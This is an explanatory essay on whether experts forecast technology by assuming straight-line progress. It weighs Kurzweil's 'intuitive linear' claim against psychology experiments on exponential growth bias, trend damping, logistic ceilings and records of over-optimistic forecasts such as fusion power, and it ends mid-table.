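# Do experts assume constant progress when they forecast technology?

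## What a linear forecast is and how to recognise one

Technology forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost or how widely people will use it at some future time. Governments, companies and research funders often ask specialists for these estimates. A common claim, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised, is that specialists assume their field will keep advancing in a straight line at today's speed. Because many technologies improve by a constant percentage rather than a constant amount, the claim goes, specialists expect results later than they arrive. If this is right, anyone who relies on an expert's date should assume an earlier one, but if it is wrong, changing the date adds an error to any the expert has already made.

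Such dates appear in debates about public budgets. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen recalled that during the negotiation of the current EU budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". By May 2025 she expected it the following year. She concluded that a budget with 90% of its money allotted from the start is too rigid. More than 70 AI scientists wrote to ask her to retract the new date, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The speech gives no rate of progress for either date, so a listener cannot tell whether it came from a straight line, a curve or a guess.

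### Three rules and a worked example

Suppose a country has 100 gigawatts of some kind of power station, up from 80 a year ago. That is an increase of 20 gigawatts, or 25%. What will capacity be in ten years?

The simplest forecast is that capacity stays at 100 gigawatts. *Linear extrapolation* adds the same amount each year, so adding 20 gigawatts a year for ten years gives 300 gigawatts. *Exponential extrapolation* multiplies by the same factor each year, so ten years of 25% growth give 100 × 1.25¹⁰, or about 931 gigawatts.

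The two forecasts diverge slowly at first. After one year, the constant amount gives 120 and the constant percentage gives 125, a difference most people would attribute to noise. After five years, the figures are 200 and 305. Capacity reaches 1,000 after 45 years with a constant amount, but after only a little over 10 with a constant percentage. Someone who hears only those two dates might think the forecasters disagree about the technology, even though both used the same two numbers.

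*Trend damping* means forecasting growth that continues more slowly than the past trend. Its standard form comes from Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, who put several rules into one formula. Write S for the present level and T for the latest yearly growth. The forecast m years ahead is

S + (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ) × T

where φ (phi) is a number that the forecaster chooses or fits to past data. With φ at 0 the growth term vanishes and the forecast is no change. With φ at 1 every year adds T, which is linear extrapolation. Between 0 and 1, each year adds a little less than the year before, and the forecast levels off at S + T × φ/(1 − φ). Above 1, each year adds more. In the example, φ = 0.9 gives about 217 after ten years and never passes 280, while φ = 1.25 gives 931, the same as 25% growth every year.

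A forecaster can also damp the percentage growth rate instead of the amount added each year. If the 25% growth rate shrinks by a tenth of itself each year, to 22.5%, then 20.25% and so on, capacity after ten years is about 390. That forecast is damped relative to the exponential trend but lies above the straight line.

| Rule | Capacity after 10 years | Years until 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | never |
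| Damped amount (φ = 0.9) | 217 | never (levels off at 280) |
| Constant amount (linear) | 300 | 45 |
| Damped percentage | 390 | never (levels off near 840) |
| Constant percentage (exponential) | 931 | about 10 |

A linear forecast implies a percentage growth rate that falls sharply over time. Adding 20 a year to a starting value of 100 is 20% growth in the first year but only about 7% in the tenth, when the 20 is added to 280. So an expert who expects a fast percentage trend to fade, for whatever reason, can make a nearly linear forecast without assuming constant yearly gains.

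Forecasting specialists also use damping. Gardner and McKenzie tested their formula, with φ held between 0 and 1, on 1,001 series of sales, economic and population figures, and compared it with a model that always assumes a straight line. The straight line often overshot at long range. Averaged over all horizons, the typical error was 16.2% with damping allowed and 18.1% without it; eighteen periods ahead, the figures were 21.7% and 24.8%. They thought exponential trends "probably a dangerous option in an automatic forecasting model". Twenty-five years later, *Damped trend exponential smoothing* (McKenzie and Gardner, 2010) described the method as well established. The statisticians Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos leave exponential trends out of their textbook because they "tend to produce poor forecasts" (*A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, OTexts).

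It is less clear how far this applies to technology. Most of the 1,001 series were quarterly or monthly, with erratic trends, and no forecast ran more than six years ahead. Gardner and McKenzie broke down a smaller sample by type, and most of its yearly series had a strong trend. The fitting procedure damped the trend in only about a fifth of the yearly series, and the damped model did about as well on them as the straight line. A technology that has improved every year for decades resembles those yearly series more than it resembles a company's monthly sales.

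### A straight line in which variable?

Whether a forecast is linear depends on the quantity plotted on the vertical axis. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of 100 is 2, that of 1,000 is 3, and each year of 25% growth adds about 0.097. Steady percentage growth therefore becomes a straight line when the logarithm of capacity is plotted against time. An engineer who extends that line with a ruler forecasts 931, not 300, and can truthfully describe the method as "just extending the line". Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, which appears as a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

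The same problem arises between a total and its yearly additions. Someone who expects builders to install 20 gigawatts each year forecasts no change in the annual market, but linear growth in total capacity. Whether that looks like stagnation or steady progress depends on whether the reader is looking at annual additions or the total.

A "percent complete" figure depends on a choice of variable that it doesn't show. Suppose a country's capacity started at 1 gigawatt, grew by 25% a year, and reached 100 after about 21 years, and the goal is 1,000. Measured in gigawatts, the country is about 10% of the way there, and extending its average yearly gain gives a wait of nearly 190 more years. Measured in factors of ten, it has taken two steps out of three, so it is 67% of the way there, with about 10 years to go at the same growth rate. Both calculations are correct. An expert who answers "about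 10%" has chosen a scale, perhaps without noticing, and the person who asked usually doesn't know which one. A goal like "human reasoning" doesn't even have an agreed unit.

A linear extrapolation, as defined above, adds a constant amount to the quantity itself in each period. If a forecast is a straight line in some other variable, that variable should be named.

### Forecasts, targets, plans and scenarios

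Many numbers quoted as failed predictions were never predictions. *Forecasting, planning and goals* (Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, OTexts) separates three things that businesses often confuse. A forecast is an attempt to predict the future as accurately as possible from everything known at the time. A goal, or target, is what someone would like to happen. A plan is a set of actions meant to make forecasts match goals.

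The difference between a forecast and a target or plan matters because targets and plans can miss for reasons unrelated to how people expect a technology to grow. A minister who announces 500 gigawatts by 2035 may privately expect 350, or may have chosen a figure low enough to beat. A project manager has good reason to promise a completion date that the team can meet even if things go badly. If a project gets the same budget every year, its schedule may well look linear because its funding is constant.

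Scenarios are easy to mistake for forecasts because they come from specialists, give numbers for future years and look the same on a chart. A policy scenario works out what would follow from a stated set of assumptions. The best-known examples are in the *World Energy Outlook* (WEO), the annual report of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. "None of the scenarios in the WEO are a forecast", the IEA states in *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025). Its Current Policies Scenario is based on enacted laws, and its Stated Policies Scenario adds intentions that governments have announced but not yet legislated. Two others work backwards from a goal, such as net zero emissions by 2050. The 2026 edition has five scenarios, according to Beer (2026) in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*.

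A scenario's rules can determine the shape of its curve, as the IEA's projections for Japanese cars show. Japan's fuel standards aim for about 4 litres per 100 kilometres in 2030. In the Current Policies Scenario, new cars stay at about 4 litres after that because the IEA assumes that nobody strengthens the standard. In the Stated Policies Scenario, they improve to about 3 litres by 2050 because the IEA assumes that governments keep tightening it. We can't infer from the flat line whether the IEA's analysts believe that Japanese engineers will stop improving engines in 2030. The agency says that its Current Policies Scenario tends to show new technologies spreading more slowly than they have in recent years, since it includes obstacles such as weak grids and lack of finance.

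The IEA has defended its record by distinguishing scenarios from predictions. Critics accused it of underestimating solar and wind power year after year. In its answers to common questions about the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), the agency agreed that growth had "far outstripped" many projections, but replied that those projections reflected the policies of their day and that it does not try to guess future policy. China, for instance, greatly strengthened its solar targets after 2007. This is a fair reply to the charge of bad prediction, but a scenario can also be wrong about what its own assumptions would lead to. One could check this in places where policy didn't change. The reply also leaves many readers without the prediction they wanted. Headlines about the 2025 edition presented the Current Policies Scenario as a prediction of rising oil and gas use, as Sustainability by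 Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* (2025) points out, although the report expressly warns against that reading.

The IEA publishes its forecasts in a separate series from its scenarios. *Renewables 2025* (2025) forecasts deployment up to 2030, and *Renewables 2026* (2026) extends the forecasts to 2031. These forecasts can be checked for bias, but the scenarios cannot, because only a forecast commits its maker to a belief about what will happen.

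### Comparing a forecast with three simple ones

To find the shape of an expert's forecast of a measurable quantity, one can see where it falls among three simple forecasts for the same year: no change, change by a constant amount each year, and change by a constant percentage each year. One computes all three from the history the expert could see at the time, without later revisions.

In the power station example, a forecast of 290 is almost on the straight line. A forecast of 500 implies average growth of 17.5% a year, so the expert expects the yearly additions to rise while the percentage falls. A forecast of 1,200 implies 28%, which means acceleration. A forecast date can be read the same way if it is tied to a number. An expert who expects 1,000 gigawatts in 25 years is assuming average growth of just under 10% a year, which is slower than the recent percentage growth but much faster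 than adding a constant amount each year.

Simple forecasting rules are useful benchmarks because they are hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, cites Steve Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses did no better than assuming no change. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond propose a simple trend model as the benchmark for other technology forecasts.

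The result depends on how many years of past growth the calculation uses. Suppose the same country had 20 gigawatts five years ago. Average growth over those five years was then 16 gigawatts, or 38%, a year. The constant-amount forecast falls slightly, from 300 to 260 gigawatts, but the constant-percentage forecast rises from 931 to 2,500. An expert who forecast 931 would seem to expect exponential growth to continue if we compared the forecast with last year's growth, but to expect growth to slow sharply if we compared it with the five-year average. Any judgement about a forecast therefore needs to state the period used, and it deserves more trust if it holds for several periods.

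When growth is slow, linear and exponential forecasts are too similar to distinguish. If capacity grew 3% last year to reach 100, a linear forecast gives 129 after ten years and an exponential one gives 134, which is too close to tell which method an expert used. The comparison works only if the quantity has been growing quickly or the forecast looks far ahead.

A forecast's shape is also easy to confuse with its accuracy. A forecast of 300 is linear whatever happens next, and it will prove accurate if growth slows and capacity reaches 310.

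Even a forecast that lands on the straight line doesn't reveal how the expert reached it. The S-shaped curve is the most common growth curve in the studies covered by *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation. Growth on such a curve is nearly exponential at first and slows as the technology approaches a ceiling. If capacity rose from 80 to 100 gigawatts in the past year, an expert who fitted a logistic curve, the usual S-shape, with a ceiling of 333 would forecast 300 after ten years, the same as the straight line. An expert who expected five more years of 25% growth and then none would say 305. One who saw a three-in-four chance of no growth and a one-in-four chance of continued 25% growth, and reported the average, would say 308. None of them expects capacity to grow by a steady 20 gigawatts a year. To tell them apart, one needs their stated reasons or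 their forecasts for the years in between. After five years, the first would forecast about 221 gigawatts, the second 305 and the third about 151.

The evidence is also skewed, because the best-known forecasts are mostly the embarrassing ones, and a correct forecast of "about ten years" is rarely retold. Anyone who collects famous cases of technology outrunning the specialists will conclude that specialists predict too little progress, even if they predict too much just as often. Farmer and Lafond consider the accuracy of expert forecasts very hard to assess in any case. Better samples are those chosen before the outcomes were known, such as every edition of an annual forecast or every answer to a survey.

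## The case that experts think in straight lines

### Kurzweil's argument

The best-known version of the claim comes from Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argues that technology improves by a constant factor in each period, or often by a growing one. He says forecasters tend to assume that progress will continue at its current speed, and he calls this the "intuitive linear" view.

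Kurzweil attributes this to how people experience change rather than to bad mathematics. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. If capacity grows 25% a year from 100 gigawatts, it reaches 111.8 halfway through the first year, while a straight line to the year-end figure of 125 passes through 112.5. Nobody working in the industry would notice the gap. Kurzweil says people also get used to each new pace, and recent experience crowds out the memory of slower years. So "even sophisticated commentators" assume the current pace will continue for the next ten or hundred years. On this account, a long career in a field doesn't prevent the mistake, because each short stretch of it looks straight.

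Kurzweil's main example comes from a debate about nanotechnology. A Nobel laureate on the panel said that nobody would see self-replicating nanoscale devices for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was a fair estimate of the work at the speed of 2001, but that this speed doubles every decade, so the work would take only 25 calendar years. Ten years at twice the 2001 speed would complete 20 years' worth of work, the next ten at four times would complete 40, and five more at eight times would complete the last 40. This calculation uses for each decade the speed reached only at its end. If the speed rises smoothly, the answer is about 30 years.

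Kurzweil cuts seventy years from a laureate's hundred-year forecast by assuming that the laureate was measuring work at today's speed and that this speed doubles every decade. The remark he quotes doesn't mention speed, and the laureate may have meant little more than "not in any future worth planning for".

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, adds another cause, which he calls "scientist's pessimism". Researchers know the difficulties of today's problem in detail but don't account for the better tools they will have later. A researcher could make this mistake without extrapolating a trend. Their training also rewards caution. In 2003 *Time* magazine held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of DNA's structure and asked the speakers about the next fifty years. Kurzweil says nearly all of them used the past fifty as their model. James Watson, who co-discovered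 the structure, expected drugs within fifty years that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that such drugs were five to ten years away, since researchers had already produced the effect in mice by blocking one gene.

Some of Kurzweil's cases were already settled when he wrote about them. The chess champion Garry Kasparov scoffed at computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Sceptics in the mid-1980s dismissed an Internet of some tens of thousands of nodes that was doubling every year, and biochemists in 1990 doubted that anyone could sequence the human genome in fifteen years. These cases all favour Kurzweil, but he chose them knowing how they had ended. The nanotechnology and weight-loss cases were still open, and his own dates for them were wrong. His 25 years for nanotechnology ended in January 2026 without the devices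 that the panel had argued about, and his ten years for Watson's drug ended without it. (Semaglutide and the similar drugs that did arrive work largely by making people eat less.) Two misses are weak evidence about technology in general, but they do show that shortening an expert's timeline can go too far.

Kurzweil's claim is also narrower than many retellings of it. He thinks people overestimate progress in the short term, because they leave out necessary details, and underestimate it in the long term. He counts the Internet share bubble of 1997 to 2000 as the opposite error, in which investors recognised an exponential trend but expected it to move faster than it could.

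### Continuing a series of numbers

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people rising series and asked them to continue each one by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that nine in ten participants gave answers below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of it. People did even worse with graphs than with numbers.

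Three years later, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether more data would improve people's forecasts. They showed 128 psychology undergraduates series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, described as yearly observations. They asked the students what value the process would reach after the same number of years again if it continued "uninhibited", and gave them 20 seconds for each problem. Some groups saw only three of the numbers (3, 20, 148), while others saw seven numbers covering the same period.

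Students gave worse answers when they saw more numbers, and those who saw seven gave answers roughly a third as large as those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this because they thought people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as the numbers get closer together. If the same holds for specialists, an analyst who checks a field every month will see less growth than one who checks every five years. That would fit Kurzweil's complaint about scientists immersed in detail, but the students had only 20 seconds and an analyst has a whole career, so the result may not carry over.

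The line that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the five-number results puts the typical student's answer for the series ending in 148 at about 440, while the exponential value four steps on is about 8,100. Adding the last difference, 93, four more times gives 520, so the typical answer was lower than even a straight-line extrapolation.

Wagenaar and his colleagues thought that people who answer like this understand that the quantity multiplies but apply too small a factor. In the 1975 experiments, people who continued a series one year at a time used the same multiplier at each step, which they would not have done if they were adding a fixed amount. The British psychologist Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued instead that people continue a quadratic curve, one whose yearly gains grow by a constant amount. His more basic objection was that no continuation of a series is "correct"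 unless the experimenter states the rule behind it, which Wagenaar's group hadn't done.

In a 1983 experiment that Jones reanalysed, Canadian participants learned that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and that inflation would stay at 70% a year. They were asked for the price 13 years later. The right answer is $2,971, but their median answer was $20.70. Jones's quadratic gives $55.40, which is much closer to the median. A straight line that adds the last yearly increase of $1.24 thirteen times gives $19.12, which is closer still.

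More recent experiments allow the same comparison for an epidemic. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told one group of participants that an outbreak was growing by 9% a day and asked how many cases there would be later. Another question used a rate of 26%. The correct answers imply that the outbreaks started with 974 cases and grew for 30 days. For the two outbreaks, the straight line in the table adds the first day's increase every day. In the other two rows, it adds the last known increase.

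| Problem | Typical answer | Straight line | Constant percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, four steps on (Wagenaar and Timmers) | about 440 | 520 | about 8,100 |
| Price at 70% inflation, 13 years on (Jones) | $20.70 | $19.10 | $2,971 |
| Outbreak growing 9% a day (Schonger and Sele) | 5,000 | 3,600 | 12,923 |
| Outbreak growing 26% a day (Schonger and Sele) | 15,000 | 8,600 | 999,253 |

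Every typical answer is much nearer to the straight line than to the correct value, which is 2.6 to about 140 times higher. "Linear" is therefore a fair rough description of the size of people's answers. Some people do seem to actually assume straight-line growth. In the first experiment of *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected retirement savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

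However, the way people extend falling series is evidence against a literal straight line. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar asked 35 students to continue series that shrink by a constant percentage, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403. A straight line through the last two numbers drops below zero the next year. Most students instead expected too little decline, though they did much better than people do with rising series, and the best quarter got it right. Engineers forecasting technology often track a falling cost, so they often face this easier version of the problem.

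### Loans and a virus

Exponential growth bias also appears where mistakes cost money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used American surveys that asked people the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. If the total is $1,200, the yearly rate is about 35%, not 20%, because the borrower repays the loan month by month and so owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Households with more of the bias borrowed more, saved less and gained more from financial advice, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between households. They also had lower net worth, according to the summary by Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. These are correlations. People deal with loans for decades, so if experience alone cured the bias,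 one would expect it to have done so here.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies conducted with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their estimates formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

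The other two studies tried to correct the error. In one, some participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly picture steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates of the past week curved upwards more than the other participants' did, as the real figures had. In the last study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half had to work towards it in three-day steps, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of the people who estimated it directly.

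Both corrections also raised support for social distancing, though the statistical evidence was not overwhelming (p = 0.019 and p = 0.024). Lammers and colleagues note that earlier research had found the bias hard to correct, and they suspect that the personal threat made people more willing to learn. If reading three sentences can reduce the error, experts who see a growth chart every year may have reduced theirs long ago.

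The last study also shows how easily a test of arithmetic can become a test of what people expect to happen. Fifteen days of doubling every three days is a 32-fold increase. But nobody told the participants that the doubling would continue, and governments were closing schools and shops to stop it. A low guess could come from poor arithmetic or from a belief that the closures would work. Working in three-day steps may have improved people's arithmetic, or it may have nudged them to assume that the doubling would continue.

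### Does expertise remove the bias?

Kurzweil was criticising experts, not students, borrowers or online volunteers. *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) offers the most direct comparison between experts and lay people, using four experiments on judgements of economic growth. At growth rates above 1% a year, both groups clearly underestimated the effect of growth, though the experts were less far off. Presenting the problem as a financial investment improved accuracy slightly, but incentives did not.

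One question put to participants, according to Mother Jones (2009), was how much an economy would grow in 25 years at 5% a year. The answer is 238.64%, so the economy more than triples. About nine in ten participants guessed too low, and only 10 to 15% guessed between half and twice the true value, according to the passage that Econlib (2009) quotes. That range is 119% to 477%, and it includes the 125% that comes from adding 5% twenty-five times. At least seven in ten participants therefore guessed less than linear growth would give, so calling their answers linear understates their error.

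The *Mother Jones* writer also tried the question. He guessed that 5% growth doubles an economy in about 12 years, so he expected it to quadruple. Because doubling actually takes about 14 years, his answer was too high, but only moderately. Using a rough rule instead of intuition removed most of the error. Many kinds of expertise probably work this way. A chip designer doesn't need a feel for exponential curves if everyone in the industry knows how long a doubling takes.

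Other studies suggest that knowledge shrinks the bias. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones, and those who knew more mathematics underestimated less. Experience of fast growth also helps. In a follow-up to the 1983 inflation experiment in Israel, where prices had been rising fast for years, the Israelis underestimated less than the Canadians had, but still fell well short of the right answers.

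Experience may only teach people to expect big numbers, though, without giving them much feel for growth. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, experienced participants in the 1975 experiments named larger numbers but were hardly more sensitive to how fast a series was growing. A veteran forecaster with that habit would do well on a technology that grew at the field's usual speed and badly on one that grew much faster.

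Experts also have software, but it makes intuition unnecessary only if they see the need to use it and know what to calculate. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were too confident in their answers to questions about exponential growth and in their ability to answer such questions with a spreadsheet. The experiment in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, a paper in *Decision Analysis*, separated arithmetic mistakes from misunderstandings of how growth works. A pocket calculator can fix only the arithmetic mistakes. It seems unlikely that many battery engineers misunderstand compounding in that way, but it is harder to say whether they bother to calculate it when a journalist asks them to forecast a date.

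### From a number series to a forecast

Schonger and Sele's figures show how far off specialists' dates would be if they had the bias in full. At 9% growth a day, the median participant's estimate for day 30 was a number of cases that the outbreak would reach on day 19. At 26%, the outbreak would reach the median estimate on day 12. The 9% case is closer to a typical technology forecast, because 30 days at 9% multiply cases by 13, and ten years at 25% multiply capacity by 9. An engineer who underestimated by the same proportion would forecast about 360 gigawatts for the power stations in the earlier example, instead of 931, and the country would pass 360 in less than six years. Experts who underestimate less than lay people, as Christandl and Fetchenhauer's did, would be off by less.

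The bias would probably be smaller still in practice, because forecasting one's own field is easier than the experimental task. Wagenaar's students saw an unfamiliar series and had 20 or 30 seconds to answer, and in the 1977 study they were told not to apply formal rules. A specialist has seen the trend many times and can spend a week on the forecast. The chart often has a logarithmic axis, which makes people's guesses much more accurate, according to *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. Many fields also describe growth in doubling times, which reduced the bias in Schonger and Sele's experiment. These advantages are weakest for the kind of forecast that Kurzweil collected, an offhand answer on a conference panel about a goal that nobody has plotted progress toward. So the experiments make his claim plausible for remarks like Watson's, but much less plausible for a published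 model of solar capacity.

Specialists also have to judge whether a growth rate will hold, and it often doesn't. Schonger and Sele note that epidemics and similar processes run into limits, so a logistic curve may describe the long run better than an exponential one. Most of the experiments told participants to suppose that the process went on uninhibited, or that inflation stayed at 70%, so they don't measure how well people judge when growth will slow.

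## The case that experts' errors have other causes

A specialist who forecasts less growth than the past trend implies may have miscalculated the compounding, or may expect growth to slow. Forecasters who expected growth to slow have often done well. In other cases, specialists predicted that a technology would arrive by a certain date and it did not, which a failure to grasp compounding cannot explain.

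### Damping a trend on purpose

People who extend a rising series by eye usually draw it too low, and people who extend a falling one usually draw it too high, a tendency called damping. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 350 MBA students 18 series that differed in trend, randomness and layout on the page. They compared the students' forecasts with those of a simple regression, and found that the trend affected the two sets of forecasts differently. They wrote that damping "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense".

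The usual explanation was that people start from the last point on the graph and adjust too little for the trend. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested this by showing people graphs of 50 noisy sales figures and asking them to mark the next eight. If people always adjust too little, their forecasts for a rising series should always be too low. In the first experiment, with 662 people in the final analysis, forecasts were too low for most curves that were getting steeper, but too high for rising curves that were clearly flattening out. In a second experiment, which used straight lines, people underestimated the steep ones and overestimated the shallow ones. They seemed to be adjusting every trend towards a moderate rate.

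Part of that pull came from the other graphs in the session, since people gave higher forecasts for the same graph when the rest were steeper. So the third experiment showed each person a single graph. The 965 people in that analysis still forecast too low for straight and accelerating trends and, to a lesser degree, too high for flattening ones. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people have a sense, learned from experience, of how fast things normally grow. People generally relied on it more when the points were noisier, as a careful statistician would.

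One can write this as a weighted average:

expected growth = w × observed growth + (1 − w) × typical growth

where w lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the data get noisier. Suppose w is 0.7 and typical growth is 5% a year. Someone who sees 25% growth then expects 19%, and forecasts 569 gigawatts after ten years for the power stations in the earlier example, instead of 931. Someone who sees 2% growth expects 2.9%.

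Damping the trend was a mistake in the laboratory, because the computer kept generating points on the old curve, but it often improves forecasts of real data. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) describes a test on the 3,003 series of a large forecasting competition. The fitting procedure damped the trend in 84% of them, and almost to nothing in about half of those. Gardner also tried the method on a real inventory system, where it cut the money tied up in stock by 7%, or $30 million, compared with the existing method. Forecasts that assumed a straight line consistently overestimated demand.

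Gardner reads the damping number φ as a measure of how long trends last. The average run before a trend changes is φ/(1 − φ) periods, so φ = 0.9 corresponds to nine years if the data are yearly. That looks too cautious for a technology that has improved steadily for forty years, and Gardner accepts that the method may forecast too little for strongly trending series. The standard version also caps φ at 1, which gives a straight-line forecast. An analyst who applies it to raw gigawatts therefore can't forecast more than 300, however fast capacity has been compounding. A cautious software default can thus produce the same forecast that Kurzweil blames on intuition.

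None of this shows that specialists damp trends well. Harvey and Reimers recruited web users and members of a rewards scheme, who knew only what the graph showed about the sales figures. Damping that suits the average series will also fail on unusual ones, such as those for technologies that become famous for their growth.

### Ceilings, shortages and ridicule

The theoretical reason to expect damping is that growth uses up whatever feeds it. In the logistic model, a quantity y with ceiling K grows at a yearly rate of

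r × (1 − y/K)

where r is the growth rate when there is unlimited room. While y is small next to K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. When y reaches half of K, the percentage rate has fallen to half of r, and after that even the yearly additions shrink. Harvey and Reimers list animal populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies among the many things that grow roughly like this.

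Nobody can determine K, the ceiling, from the early data. The table shows logistic curves fitted to the same two figures as before, 80 gigawatts a year ago and 100 now, each with a different ceiling.

| Ceiling (gigawatts) | Forecast for next year | Forecast for ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 122.6 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 124.3 | 563 |
| 10,000 | 124.9 | 876 |
| None | 125.0 | 931 |

Next year's figure will do little to show which of these curves is right, yet their ten-year forecasts differ by a factor of three. The forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from other evidence, and a specialist should have an advantage there. Some ceilings follow from arithmetic. For example, if 60% of households own a device, ownership can't grow by 25% a year for three more years. Other ceilings depend on land, materials or the grid, and can change.

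Ajay Gambhir, a researcher at Imperial College London, talked to Quartz about such limits in 2021. A rise in the price of polysilicon, a key material for panels, had just pushed solar prices up slightly after years of decline. "There could be floors these prices smash into on their way down", Gambhir said. But when Gambhir checked 2014 forecasts of the cost of offshore wind, the cost had fallen faster than any of them predicted. Specialists can be right that a limit exists but expect it much too soon.

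Gambhir also suggested that forecasts come out low because experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they say that a cost will drop by 80% in ten years, even though solar costs had done so. A forecaster who predicts such a drop looks foolish at once and can be proved right only years later, whereas many others share the mistake when a forecast near the consensus is wrong. If this is what happens, experts publish forecasts of smaller cost reductions than they really expect, and teaching them about compounding won't fix that, though an anonymous survey might. But this is one researcher's impression of a profession, and a forecaster who really does expect slower progress would publish the same number.

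### Dates that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Simon and Newell had been too optimistic about this milestone, while Kasparov, who had scoffed at computer chess, had been too pessimistic.

Fusion power has the longest record of forecasts that were too early. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that researchers would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked panels of experts about future inventions using what became known as the Delphi method. The experts answered questionnaires separately, saw a summary of the group's answers and could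 then revise their own. Their median estimate for controlled fusion power was in the mid-1980s. The answers were anonymous, so fear of ridicule should have mattered less than usual, but the estimate was still decades too early.

Some of experts' errors come from the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take even when similar projects have overrun. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported that students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average and took about 55. The people who know most about a technology are often the ones building it, so their forecasts are partly estimates of how long their own work will take. The partners in ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, planned in 2006 to switch it on in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034.

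Fusion researchers can fairly blame a lack of funding for some of their missed dates. A 1976 plan by the US energy research agency gave several dates for a demonstration reactor, each with its own budget, and actual funding soon fell below the lowest budget in the plan that led to a reactor. Because the dates depended on funding, missing them is little evidence of how anyone extrapolates.

Enthusiasts also forget to ask whether anybody will want a technology. In *the future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay looks back at 1960s forecasts by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, and notes that automated grocery stores had become feasible but people didn't want them. Kay also argues that someone who in 1966 had projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected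 too little only in electronics, and Kurzweil draws many of his best cases from electronics and related fields.

Other surveys also find that forecasts miss in both directions. The business scholar Steven Schnaars reviewed thirty years of published forecasts for new technologies, products and markets. According to Gardner, he found mostly over-forecasting, with the largest errors in forecasts that assumed accelerating growth. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that forecasts are far too optimistic, but lists wireless telephony and computers as technologies that people underestimated. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, found that some factory technologies of the 1980s disappointed, while manufacturers took up the internet in the 1990s much faster than predicted. More recent forecasts for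 hydrogen and carbon capture proved too optimistic, while the solar scenarios proved too low.

### Scoring whole collections of old forecasts

Anecdotes can support any of these accounts, so several researchers have scored large sets of forecasts. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight technologists to rate 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute had called very likely by 2000. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared predicted dates with actual ones. Carie Mullins, who had worked on that study, led a larger follow-up for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which also covered population, energy and the economy.

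*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected predictions about land warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each predicted technology existed anywhere in the world.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Share correct | Could a forecast fail by being too late? |
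|---|---|---|---|---|
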